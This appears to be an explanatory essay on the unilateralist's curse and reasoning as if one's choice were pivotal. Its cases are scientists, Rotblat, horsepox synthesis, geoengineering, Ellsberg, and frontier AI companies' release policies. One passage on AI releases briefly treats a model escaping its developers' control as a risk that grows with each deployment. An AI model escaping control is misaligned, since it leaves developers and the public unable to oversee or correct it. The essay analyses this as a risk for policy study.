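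The same paper notes that a voter is willing to defer to peers only if they share his basic objective. The scientists can learn from a colleague's choice only if it depends on his evidence about the result. A colleague who requires 80% confidence before publishing will stay silent even with a good impression, because that gives him only 75%. If two of the four are that strict, their silence is uninformative, and the chance of benefit in the pivotal case is 25% instead of 4%. The silence of a colleague whose employer forbids publication is also uninformative.

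### How sure can she be that the signals are any good?

With twenty scientists, the formula gives a chance of benefit in the pivotal case of about 1 in 387 million. That figure isn't believable, because it depends on the model describing the scientists' judgment correctly.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that results of this type alarm nearly everyone at first sight, so that a beneficial result makes a good impression only 30% of the time and a harmful one 20% of the time. Otherwise the usual 75% and 25% apply. If nineteen naive colleagues are all silent, the chance of benefit is now about 5%, some ten million times higher than the formula's figure. Nineteen bad impressions are strong evidence of harm if the scientists judge well, but they could also arise because the subject alarms people. With only four silent colleagues, allowing for this possibility raises the chance of benefit from 4%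 to 17%.

Doubts like this can overturn results about large groups. Mandler (2012), in *The fragility of information aggregation in large elections*, adds a little uncertainty about how likely each signal is when a given candidate is better. The candidate less likely to be the right one can then win a large election with near certainty, even when the model is arbitrarily close to the classical one. So once a few silent colleagues have pushed the chance well below her bar, any extra precision in that number is meaningless.

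Some people can't put a single probability on benefit, and this affects how they can reason about being pivotal. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* examines jurors who know how accurate their signals are but have only a range for the prior probability that the defendant is innocent. They judge each option by its worst case within that range. According to the paper, such a juror can no longer decide by supposing that her vote is pivotal.

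When our scientist compared publishing with staying silent, the cases in which somebody else publishes cancelled because they had the same weight on both sides. If she instead judges each option by its own worst case, she may assume that benefit is unlikely when she evaluates publishing and likely when she evaluates silence. She is then using different probabilities for the two options, so those cases need not cancel.

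Randomizing can also be the best choice when judged by its worst case. Suppose our scientist is the only one who could publish, and thinks the chance of benefit is between 40% and 80%. If she publishes, she is at least 40% likely to have chosen correctly, and if she stays silent, at least 20%. If she tosses a coin, the chance is 50% whatever the truth. The same paper describes a result by Ellis (2016) about majority voting. When every signal leaves jurors with a range of probabilities that extends to both sides of 50%, it is an equilibrium for all of them to toss coins, and a larger jury does no better. Larger juries do better again if the ranges that follow from different signals don't overlap.

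Judging by the worst case is a popular approach to disasters that nobody can put odds on, and people who use it can't simply add the pivotal correction. But most people who say they can't give a probability could probably still say whether they think benefit is more likely than harm. A rough figure is enough, because the correction often moves the estimate far past the threshold for taking the step.

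### Noise and bias

The correction deals with noise, meaning errors that differ between people and are too high as often as too low. It does little about a bias that everybody shares, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as a separate problem from the unilateralist's curse.

The table below uses the bell-curve model to give the chance that five actors take a step worth −1, first when their errors average zero and then when they all overestimate by 1 without knowing it.

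| Rule | Errors average zero | Everyone overestimates by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 58% | 97% |
| Shared threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 50% |
| Pooled information | 1% | 50% |

With the shared bias, a step worth −1 looks on average like a step worth 0, so a majority vote and pooled information do no better than a coin toss. Voting and pooling remove errors that differ between people, but not the one they share. The threshold still helps, since 50% is far better than 97%, but only because it makes the group more cautious in general. To correct the bias, the actors would need to learn its size from outside the group, for instance by comparing their past forecasts with what happened.

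A bias is easier to handle when only one actor has it, because the others' silence is independent evidence against her opinion. If all five use the threshold but one overestimates by 1, the group takes the step 19% of the time instead of 8%.

Self-interest creates a less obvious problem, since a scientist who wants the credit for publishing also chooses the estimates that go into the correction. She may tell herself that her colleagues probably haven't looked, that they all rely on the same old dataset, or that they are timid people with different priorities. Each of these might be true, and any of them could raise the answer from 4% to 50% or more. She could reason without a mistake and still reach the conclusion she wanted. It would help to write down the estimates about her colleagues before forming an opinion of the result, or to have someone with nothing to gain supply them.

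### Imagining how the others would vote

If the full calculation needs too much information, the scientist could fall back on the imagined majority vote and publish only if she thinks most of those who could publish would approve. This doesn't help if she knows nothing about their opinions, but Bostrom and colleagues say it removes the group's bias entirely if everyone predicts the others' views accurately.

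The predictions have to be very good for the rule to come close to a real vote. Suppose each of the five scientists correctly judges which way the majority leans 90% of the time, and they err independently. If the majority opposes publishing, there is a 41% chance that at least one scientist thinks it is in favor. The group then publishes 47% of harmful results overall, compared with 76% under the naive rule and 10% under an actual vote. The curse comes back because the five people now make separate guesses about the vote, and the most optimistic guess decides. Even if each guess were right 98% of the time, they would publish 19% of harmful results.

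Shared evidence is also a problem for this rule. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a society in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Whatever he approves of then counts as multilateral and whatever he opposes counts as unilateral, even if the other 10% follow many different gurus and all agree that he is wrong. The commenter recalls that Phil Tetlock, who studies forecasting, recommends becoming more confident when forecasters who usually differ agree. A scientist who imagines a vote should therefore count independent sources of opinion rather than people.

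She must also decide who gets a vote. When Bostrom and colleagues discuss Ellsberg, they suggest that the rule might have allowed his leak if the electorate had included outsiders as well as officials with access. But outsiders can't judge a secret they don't know. To get around this, a footnote to the working paper suggests that the experts imagine outsiders knew the secret, and ask whether they would then vote to release it into the actual world, where few people know it. This takes two hypothetical steps, and people have trouble with even one. An enthusiast could also choose an electorate that agrees with her. To use the imagined vote, she doesn't need to know how large people's errors are, but she does need to know their opinions well, and a lone actor usually doesn't.

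### Setting a stricter bar

An actor can also set a higher bar for evidence in advance and act only if the evidence clears it. In the bell-curve model, setting that bar requires a rough idea of how many people could act and how large their errors are, and these two don't matter equally.

Miscounting the actors lowers their average payoff only slightly. Five actors who use the right threshold get 0.33, and they still get about 0.32 if they believe there are three or ten of them. Misjudging the size of the errors matters more. When the typical error is twice as large as the actors think, their threshold gives them 0.19 instead of the 0.24 they would get from the right one. The naive rule would give them only 0.09, so even a badly calibrated threshold is worth using. Someone choosing a threshold should spend less effort on counting rivals and more on finding out how wrong estimates like hers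 have been in the past.

A strict threshold does most harm when nobody else could have acted. A lone actor who uses the threshold meant for five actors gets about 0.20 instead of 0.28, because she turns down many good steps that no one else will take. She still needs to know whether there are any others. The rule also requires her to tell strong evidence from weak, and it does nothing about shared bias beyond adding some general caution.

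### Asking one other person

A scientist who can't consult everybody can often still talk to one colleague she trusts. Suppose each of the five asks the next one round a table for her impression. Each publishes only if both her own impression and her colleague's are good, and ignores anything she learns from being asked. The group then publishes 24% of harmful results and misses 6% of beneficial ones, compared with 43% and 14% when all five apply the pivotal correction without talking to each other.

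This works because the colleague's impression is independent. Such a colleague wrongly approves a harmful result 25% of the time. If he relies on the same source as her, he approves whenever she does and the conversation changes nothing. If he simply agrees with her half the time and otherwise gives his own opinion, he approves 62.5% of the time when her good impression is misleading. Armstrong similarly complains that scientists whose research made flu viruses more dangerous relied partly on reviewers with "closely aligned priorities".

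One colleague's approval is also weaker evidence than it seems if the remaining colleagues follow the naive rule. It raises her confidence from 75% to 90%, but if she assumes the other three will stay silent, the chance of benefit is only 25%. If everyone asks somebody, the others' silence is weaker evidence against publishing. In the arrangement round the table, her chance of being right when pivotal is exactly 50%, so publishing is no worse than staying silent.

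So she still needs to know roughly what the others are doing, but she no longer needs to estimate the accuracy of people she has never met. She most needs a colleague whose evidence and incentives differ from hers, who will tell her honestly what he thinks, and whom she can ask without revealing the result.

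## Can a scientist or a state apply it to its own risk judgment?

In February 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He tried to forget the idea, but by the end of the year he was running experiments in Liverpool to find out whether a bomb would work. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a possible example of the unilateralist's curse. Rotblat later explained his reasons at length, so we can compare them with what he would have concluded if he had supposed that his choice was pivotal.

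### Rotblat and the atomic bomb

In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat recalls thinking that a scientist had no business working on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that other scientists, especially in Germany, wouldn't share his scruples, and he remained undecided all summer. After Germany overran Poland, he decided that Britain needed a bomb to threaten retaliation if Hitler ever had one.

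Many other physicists could have acted. Newspapers and magazines were already discussing the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes a concerted attempt by one group of physicists that spring to restrict knowledge of chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its measurements anyway. That is a clearer unilateralist situation than Rotblat's, because one team could undo the restraint of all the others.

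Rotblat couldn't have learned much from other physicists not yet working on a bomb. Some feared the consequences, and others may have thought a bomb impracticable or never considered it. He himself kept silent because of a belief about the proper work of a scientist, so a colleague would have been wrong to infer that he had weighed up a British bomb and found it harmful.

The pivotal correction also assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, and that it makes no difference if somebody else takes it too. Neither was true of the bomb. Suppose Rotblat valued a British bomb at +2 if Germany also built one, because it would deter Hitler, and at −1 if Germany didn't. If he thought a German bomb was 60% likely, the expected value of a British one was 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so he should have favored building it. If he had considered only the cases in which nobody else built a bomb,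 he would have arrived at −1, but he would have left out his main reason for wanting one and the cases that matter most in an arms race, those in which others act.

Rotblat could have applied the correction to the narrower question of whether to be the physicist who urged Britain to start a bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues probably overstate his role when they write that he "unilaterally triggered" the British project. Britain set up its first committee on the bomb in response to a memorandum that two other physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote in March 1940. If Rotblat had kept quiet, the project would probably have begun at about the same time.

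His biggest mistake was overestimating the German threat. When he reached Los Alamos in early 1944, he saw how much effort the bomb demanded even from American industry, which the war had left intact, and realized that Germany was unlikely to build one. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned. But he says most of the scientists who began the work had the same fear, so he wouldn't have discovered the mistake by imagining their opinions or asking for them.

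In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) also rejects his original reasoning about deterrence. He writes, in a passage that Miller (2005) reproduces, that if Hitler had had the bomb, Hitler's last order from the bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, whatever the retaliation.

The other scientists carried on without him. Rotblat says that some wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and others had begun to think the bomb should be used to end the war with Japan. Within about five years, the purpose of the work had changed from preventing the bomb's use to using it. So a scientist deciding whether to start something must also predict what other people will want to do with it later.

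Rotblat gave these accounts decades afterwards and may have simplified them. CERN Courier, a physics magazine, calls the 1985 essay "moralistic" and says the circumstances of his departure were far more complicated. It also says he confided in a colleague, Wertenstein, while he was still in Warsaw, so his silence may have been less complete than Bostrom and colleagues suggest.

### Horsepox: had others held back, or had they not tried?

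In 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta made live horsepox virus from pieces of DNA they had bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox isn't known to harm people, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep smallpox. A published method for making horsepox could help somebody make smallpox without getting it from either laboratory.

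Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether Evans's synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that all of them should have left alone. If each of 100 scientists had an independent 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Whether Evans was that scientist depends on what the other 99 were thinking.

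Kushner (2019), in *A Pox on Us All*, reports that Evans believed people already knew how to make such a virus and hadn't done it yet. That is plausible, since researchers had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and others had published the horsepox genome in 2006. But the work was expensive and difficult. The DNA cost about $100,000, and Noyce spent 18 months putting it together. Seth Lederman, whose company Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work, told NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) that success seemed so unlikely that the team may not have thought as much about the implications as one might expect. The cost, the odds or a lack of interest in horse diseases could easily have put off other laboratories.

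Some laboratories may also have considered the idea and rejected it as too dangerous. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result and threw out their virus stocks without publishing. Such restraint is hard for outsiders to see. But in their 2018 articles, neither Evans and Noyce nor their critic Tom Inglesby names a laboratory that had decided against making a relative of smallpox.

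Suppose ten other laboratories could have done the experiment, and they and Evans all judged such questions as well as the five scientists do. If half of the laboratories with a favorable opinion would have gone ahead, the fact that none did should have lowered Evans's confidence from 75% to 9%. If only one in twenty would have gone ahead, because the rest lacked money or interest, Evans's confidence should have fallen only to 70%. The second case seems closer to the truth, so the pivotal correction probably wouldn't have stopped the experiment.

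But instead of guessing, Evans could have asked ten colleagues whether they had thought of doing this and why they hadn't done it. Grant McFadden, another poxvirus expert, told NPR that nearly everyone in the field knows everyone else. Before the work began, there was also no dangerous result to keep secret.

### Evans's reasons and the replies

Noyce and Evans defend their work in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They wanted to test horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine, partly because historical evidence suggests that the original vaccine came from horses. They also say the techniques could help design viruses that attack cancer. They acknowledge that the same method could be used to make smallpox, but argue that talented scientists didn't need their paper to work out the method, and that anyone else would find it very hard to carry out.

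Evans also wanted to prove that it could be done, and told NPR that "someone had to bite the bullet." He had warned the World Health Organization (WHO) for years that smallpox could return in this way, and he told Kushner that nothing would be done while people were still debating whether it was possible.

Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replies that proof of possibility should never justify this kind of experiment, because it means creating a new pandemic risk to show that the risk exists. He also doubts that anyone would pay for the years of work a new vaccine would take.

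Evans was pivotal if no other laboratory would soon have made a poxvirus and published the method. In that case he was responsible for both the warning and the danger, and otherwise he added little to either. So he can't take credit for the warning and also excuse the danger by saying that somebody would have done it anyway.

Evans's best answer is that those who should prepare for misuse of the method need a demonstration, but those who would misuse it don't. He told Kushner that nothing would stop a technically sophisticated country that wanted to make smallpox. But less skilled attackers are also a worry. According to the 2019 paper on information hazards, scientists can share an easily discovered danger more freely if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, since they probably know about it already. If the likely attackers are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery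 is risky, because most of them would never have made it themselves. Evans admitted to Kushner that letting people know something can be done makes it more accessible.

So Evans and his critics disagreed about who the attackers are, and none of them had good evidence. A scientist who supposes his choice is pivotal still has to judge who they are, and a virologist probably isn't the best person to ask. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist and journal editor, told NPR that scientific expertise doesn't qualify an editor to judge how others might misuse a result.

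### Money, and a sample in a freezer

The simple model assumes that everybody wants the same outcome, but Tonix stood to gain financially if the vaccine was approved. The US government rewards companies that develop such products with a voucher for faster review of another drug. The company can sell the voucher, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans was a paid consultant to Tonix, although he told NPR that he wouldn't profit personally from sales of the vaccine.

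There was also an alternative to making the virus from scratch. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a natural sample of horsepox, collected from sick Mongolian horses in 1976. Evans contacted the agency in 2014, and it told him how a company could request the sample, but no request followed. He explained to NPR that some forgotten restriction on the sample might later have stopped Tonix from selling a vaccine. Yet the published paper described the only known specimen as unavailable, and Lederman told NPR that he wouldn't have wanted to synthesize the virus if he had known he could get a natural one. Evans thought they had discussed it, and said the confusion was probably his fault.

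This weakens the case for calling the experiment an example of the curse. A natural sample would have served much of the research purpose without giving anybody a method for making poxviruses. To see this, Evans needed to make sure that his own funder knew about the CDC's sample, rather than imagine what ten other laboratories thought.

### The journals

The decision to publish fits the model better than the experiment does. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading science journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. NPR reports that at least one journal said the paper would raise biosecurity concerns. At *PLOS One*, McFadden and about half a dozen others discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside security experts. They all concluded that its scientific value outweighed the concerns. Several people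 wrote to the journal urging it not to publish.

Inglesby points out that many journals may turn a paper down, but it takes only one to publish it. If each journal wrongly accepts a dangerous paper 25% of the time, the chance that at least one of three accepts it is 58%, and its authors can submit it to more than three.

An editor at the third journal is in a better position than the five scientists because she doesn't have to imagine that others have held back. The paper reaches her only because two other journals have turned it down. Suppose she thinks it is safe to publish, and that she and the other editors are each right 75% of the time. Her confidence should fall to 50% if she learns that one journal rejected the paper for safety reasons, and to 25% if both did. Rejections for other reasons, such as a lack of general interest, shouldn't change her opinion about safety. A journal that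 asked authors about earlier rejections on security grounds could therefore make most of the correction without any theory.

But the journal editors' decision may not have been pivotal. Lederman told NPR that a patent application would have made everything public anyway. If so, the company made the pivotal choice.

Caution can also do harm that is hard to see at the time. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins appeared not to neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues, fewer groups could then work on treatments, and when other laboratories eventually obtained the organism, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less alarming than it looked. A scientist who stays silent because she thinks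 her colleagues would disapprove makes it harder for anyone to find out whether their disapproval would be justified.

Biologists have managed such decisions better by making them together. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Bostrom and colleagues note that the pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming. The WHO committee that oversees smallpox research could have done something similar for horsepox, and Evans was a member. In 2015 he told a different WHO group that he was discussing a contract to make a poxvirus. But he didn't tell the committee about the horsepox experiment until November 2016, when he gave an unscheduled talk after it had succeeded. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at his first meeting, called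 it "a unilateral act".

### Twenty nations and one sky

Noyce and Evans also point out that they complied with Canadian rules, and that four federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. They therefore didn't rely only on their own judgment, but if smallpox came back, it would spread beyond Canada. Bostrom and colleagues warn that scientists who defer to national laws can create a new unilateralist situation between nations, in which the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

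Their main example of a state acting alone is geoengineering with sulfate aerosols, fine particles that cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In the example, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could do this. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the Earth cools by almost 1°.

A state can answer some questions about the other actors more easily than a scientist can. It knows roughly which countries have the aircraft and the money, and it can ask them what they think. Governments also usually announce their position on something this important, so their restraint is easier to interpret than a laboratory's silence. If nineteen other states have told it they refuse, it can use those refusals as evidence instead of having to imagine them.

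The state does need to decide how much weight to give the nineteen other governments' refusals. Those governments would probably rely on a small number of climate models, so the state shouldn't treat their refusals as nineteen independent judgments. If the refusals amount to three independent judgments, each as good as the state's own, a state that is 75% confident in the scheme should lower its confidence to 10%. It should be more cautious still if some of the nineteen have evidence it lacks, such as observations of their own rainfall.

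A government is also a group of people, so its rules about who must approve a decision affect how often it acts on too much optimism. If a president can order the flights alone, the country goes ahead whenever its president is too optimistic. If the legislature and an independent scientific body must also agree, the country goes ahead less often, for the same reason that the five scientists make fewer mistakes when two of them must approve. The nation most likely to act alone may therefore be the one that requires the fewest people to agree.

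### Does negotiation already solve the problem?

Armstrong accepts that the twenty nations would be cursed if each decided separately, but he doesn't expect them to. Sulfates are cheap enough that most cities could afford a project, yet it seems very unlikely that one city would try to cool the planet over everyone else's objections. Experience with pollution suggests that countries would hold long, tedious negotiations until all the powerful ones at least grudgingly accepted the result. While negotiating, they would share their information and estimates of the benefits, so nobody would need to be perfectly rational.

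He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century statesman who thought traditions and institutions contain more wisdom than any one person can work out. Institutions adapt to past problems, so Armstrong expects the curse to matter for rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, where the past is a poor guide.

He says the usual internal reviews suit ordinary research, but that there is no reason to think they work for research that could cause a pandemic. Where corruption, mismanagement or corporate influence weakens a regulator, he thinks designers have to take on the responsibility themselves. He worries less about new technologies when a government or manufacturer can quickly correct a mistake.

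Solar geoengineering seems to belong in all three areas, although Armstrong uses it to illustrate what negotiation can do. Nobody has tried it at large scale, its worst effects might be rare and hard to model, and past pollution agreements mostly covered things countries were already doing. A geoengineering treaty would also have to persuade every capable country to refrain from something cheap, while the pollution treaties had to get many countries to take costly action.

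Negotiation also doesn't pool judgments as neatly as a vote among the five scientists. Armstrong expects the less powerful objectors to be few and overruled, so the outcome would partly reflect who is powerful rather than who is right. A government that badly wants the project, or badly wants to stop it, has a reason to exaggerate its estimates.

Still, he identifies something the simple model leaves out. A state that ignores nineteen refusals can expect sanctions, lost trade or worse, which gives it a reason to hold back even if it has never heard of the unilateralist's curse. A scientist with a dangerous paper has much less to fear from her colleagues. Negotiation therefore probably restrains overoptimistic governments better than peer disapproval restrains overoptimistic scientists, at least while the government cares what other states do.

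### When countries want different temperatures

The twenty nations might disagree about how much cooling they want, as well as about what the aerosols would do. A hot country facing deadly heatwaves may want much more cooling than a cold one that benefits from longer summers, even if both accept the same forecast. Because cooling is cheap and affects everyone, the country that wants the most can provide it. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem, after the free-rider problem, in which countries contribute too little to something costly, such as cutting emissions, because they can benefit from what others do.

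Suppose five countries agree on all the facts, but want the aerosols to cool the Earth by different amounts: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3 °C. Each country's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. Any country can add cooling, but none can remove it.

| What happens | Cooling | Combined loss of the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 0 °C | 2.25 |
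| Majority vote | 0.4 °C | 1.05 |
| Best for the five together | 0.5 °C | 1.00 |
| Each acts alone | 1.3 °C | 4.20 |

When each country acts alone, the one that wants 1.3 °C provides it and the other four do nothing, which is worse for the group than no geoengineering. In 2020, Abatayo and colleagues tested this idea in a laboratory game and found that groups did engineer too much.

The pivotal correction doesn't help. The country that wants 1.3 °C learns nothing by supposing that nobody else will cool the Earth that much, because it already knew that the others prefer a warmer planet. It hasn't made a mistake about the aerosols, so it has nothing to correct, and it goes ahead.

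Real disagreements would probably involve both facts and preferences. Suppose the others' restraint convinces the keenest country that it has underestimated the side effects, and it now wants 1.0 °C of cooling instead of 1.3 °C. The five countries' combined loss would be 2.16, still worse than the 1.56 with no geoengineering. The country would harm the group even after correcting its estimate, because it is trying to do what is best for its own citizens.

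A government can find out which kind of disagreement it faces by asking whether other countries would still object if they had seen all its evidence. If they wouldn't, the disagreement is mostly about facts, and sharing the evidence should help. If they would, the government should ask whether it is entitled to go ahead anyway and decide for everyone, which is a question of fairness rather than probability.

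Bostrom and colleagues raise the fairness question with an example in which three actors could take a step. Two of them think it would be good, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it would be bad. They suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally better than a vote among the three. For geoengineering, that vote would include the many countries that could never deploy aerosols themselves. Weitzman also proposed a vote, but one that requires more than a simple majority.

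Countries might also counteract the cooling, for example by releasing gases that warm the planet. Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is milder when others can undo a step, but that they may waste resources on undoing it and end up in a tug-of-war. When Abatayo and colleagues let players counteract each other's cooling, the losses were heavy. In the example above, the country that wants no cooling and the one that wants 1.3 °C would each have a reason to keep increasing its effort until that became too expensive.

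### Would the correction have stopped Ellsberg?

A rule that scientists and states should hold back when others do might imply that Daniel Ellsberg should have kept the Pentagon Papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that an imagined vote among everyone able to leak the papers would have gone against leaking them, and many people would regard keeping them secret as a mistake.

The pivotal correction counts less against Ellsberg's decision to leak than the imagined vote does. Leaking secret documents can end a career and lead to prison, so colleagues who thought the public should see the papers had good reason to keep quiet, and their silence was very little evidence against leaking. Suppose fifty colleagues could have leaked the papers, each was as good a judge as the five scientists, and only 2% of those who favored a leak would have dared. If Ellsberg was 75% confident that leaking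 was right, the silence of all fifty should have lowered his confidence only to about 64%. In the imagined vote, he would instead have counted the opinions he expected his colleagues to hold.

This reply has a drawback, because anybody can claim that the others are merely afraid. Evans could have claimed it about laboratories that hadn't made horsepox. But a 2% chance of acting, though plausible when people face prison, is much less plausible when they expect praise. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that biology rewards scientists for sharing information, and that universities seldom give tenure for papers researchers chose not to publish. A biologist's silence despite these rewards is stronger evidence that she saw a danger.

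Bostrom and colleagues' own answer is that the curse may once have offset too much deference to authority, but this also depends on the setting. They argue that since the Enlightenment, the pressure to agree with the Church has weakened, scientists have come to value independence, and prizes go to those who publish first. They conclude that the curse may now be a greater danger in science than ever.

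Their argument is strongest for research like Evans's, where there are rewards for going first and a mistake could be very hard to reverse. It is weaker for whistleblowers, whose employers already punish them for acting alone. A government considering aerosols could be in either position. Other governments would press it to hold back, but its own citizens might reward it for going ahead after a summer of deadly heat.

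## Can an AI company apply it to its own risk judgment?

An AI company deciding whether to release a powerful model knows more about the other actors than Evans or Rotblat did, because only a handful of companies can build the most capable models and they announce most of their releases. But the five scientists all held the same result, so one publication settled the matter for everybody, whereas each AI company has a different model that may do good or harm of its own.

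### Does the first release settle the outcome?

Conditioning on being pivotal nearly fits a company's decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. People can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and pass them on, and the company can't recall them. After that, a second open model of the same ability changes little. A company considering whether to be the first to publish weights at some level of ability is therefore in nearly the same position as the scientist.

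A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model from there. It can then tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, and Armstrong worries less about technologies whose makers can quickly correct a mistake. How much harm a second such model adds depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use the least guarded model that is good enough, so a second poorly guarded model adds little harm. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developers' control, every model adds to the risk, and may do so before it is released. If five companies each run an independent 2% risk of a model escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 9.6%. A company that holds back lowers that chance by about 1.8 percentage points even if the other four go ahead.

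The scientist could ignore the cases in which a colleague published, because her own publication then changed nothing. If later releases matter too, those cases return to the calculation. With A for the case in which nobody else releases and B for the case in which somebody does,

release − hold back = P(A) × (value of the first release) + P(B) × (value of a further release)

Suppose that five companies judge their models as well as the scientists judged their result, that the models are either all beneficial or all harmful, and that the other four follow the naive rule. The first release is worth +1 or −1, and a further one adds some share of that. Here is what a company with a good impression can expect to gain by releasing:

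| Value of a further release, as a share of the first | Expected gain from releasing |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.08 |
| 10% | −0.02 |
| 25% | +0.07 |
| 100% | +0.50 |

The sign changes at about 13%. Above that, the company should go ahead on its own good impression, because its choice now also matters in the many cases where rivals have gone ahead, and the models are beneficial in four out of five of those cases.

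The result is different if further releases add harm but no benefit, since one good model might serve everybody while each bad one adds a new danger. If a further harmful release does half as much harm as the first and a further beneficial one adds no benefit, the expected result is −0.16, which is twice as strong a reason to hold back as the scientist had.

### What the companies have written about rivals

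OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision for adjusting requirements was among the points that drew criticism.

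The framework's text may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting it. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the framework to classify Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and linked to the 2025 update.

Anthropic used to commit itself to bringing the risks of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, gave that up. The version of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what it will do depending on its competitors:

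| What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay until it does |
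| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is doubling the pace of AI progress.

Under the commitment in the top row, Anthropic has to be most careful when nobody else could take the step, which is when its choice is decisive. That is the right direction, but not for reasons of evidence, since rivals that can't build a model reveal nothing about its dangers by not releasing it. The pivotal correction concerns rivals that could release the model and choose not to.

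The commitment in the middle row uses rivals' caution as a standard, but it no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If each of four rivals independently has a 90% chance of being able to make the strong argument, the chance that all four can is 66%. When several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic has not promised to delay, though Anthropic (2026) states on its policy page that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate.

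### When is it sound to relax because a rival has acted?

OpenAI's clause applies after somebody else has acted, whereas the pivotal correction requires a company to suppose that nobody else will act. So the clause can't restrain a company that is about to go first. Until a rival releases something comparable, the company holds its model to its ordinary requirements, and the clause gives it no reason to ask why rivals with similar models haven't released them.

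The clause is soundest for the company that goes second when the first release has already settled the outcome. That may be true of misuse, if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The rival's model has to be as capable as the company's own and as easy to obtain, because a weak unguarded model doesn't make a strong one harmless. The rival's release also has to be hard to reverse. If public anger would otherwise make the rival add safeguards within a month, a company that drops its own safeguards in the meantime makes that less likely.

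The clause is much harder to defend when the danger is loss of control. A rival's badly controlled model doesn't make the company's own model any safer, and relaxing the company's safeguards adds a second risk to the one the rival already poses.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out such cases if the company always judged that risk correctly. But each company judges this for itself. Suppose five companies have clauses like this one, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a rival lacks comparable safeguards. The chance that at least one relaxes by mistake is then 41%, and its weaker safeguards would give the others a real reason to relax. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps because the rival it accuses can respond.

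The damage grows if companies follow each other without checking. Suppose five companies are considering whether to drop a safeguard, and each judges the question correctly 75% of the time. If the safeguard is necessary and each company decides for itself, an average of 1.25 companies drop it. If all five drop it as soon as one does, the average is 3.8. If each company that drops it adds to the danger, following triples the expected harm. If the safeguard is useless, following raises the average number that rightly drop it only from 3.75 to about 5. The first company to move should therefore consider how its rivals will respond, which gives it a reason for extra caution that the scientist didn't have.

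### Would holding back hand the lead to less careful companies?

Anthropic says it made the change because the risk depends on what all developers do. It argues in its policy that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

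Like Rotblat's argument about a German bomb, Anthropic's argument is entirely about the cases in which others go ahead. Anthropic claims that its choice makes a difference in those cases too, so the argument doesn't rest on a mistake about probability. The question is how big that difference is.

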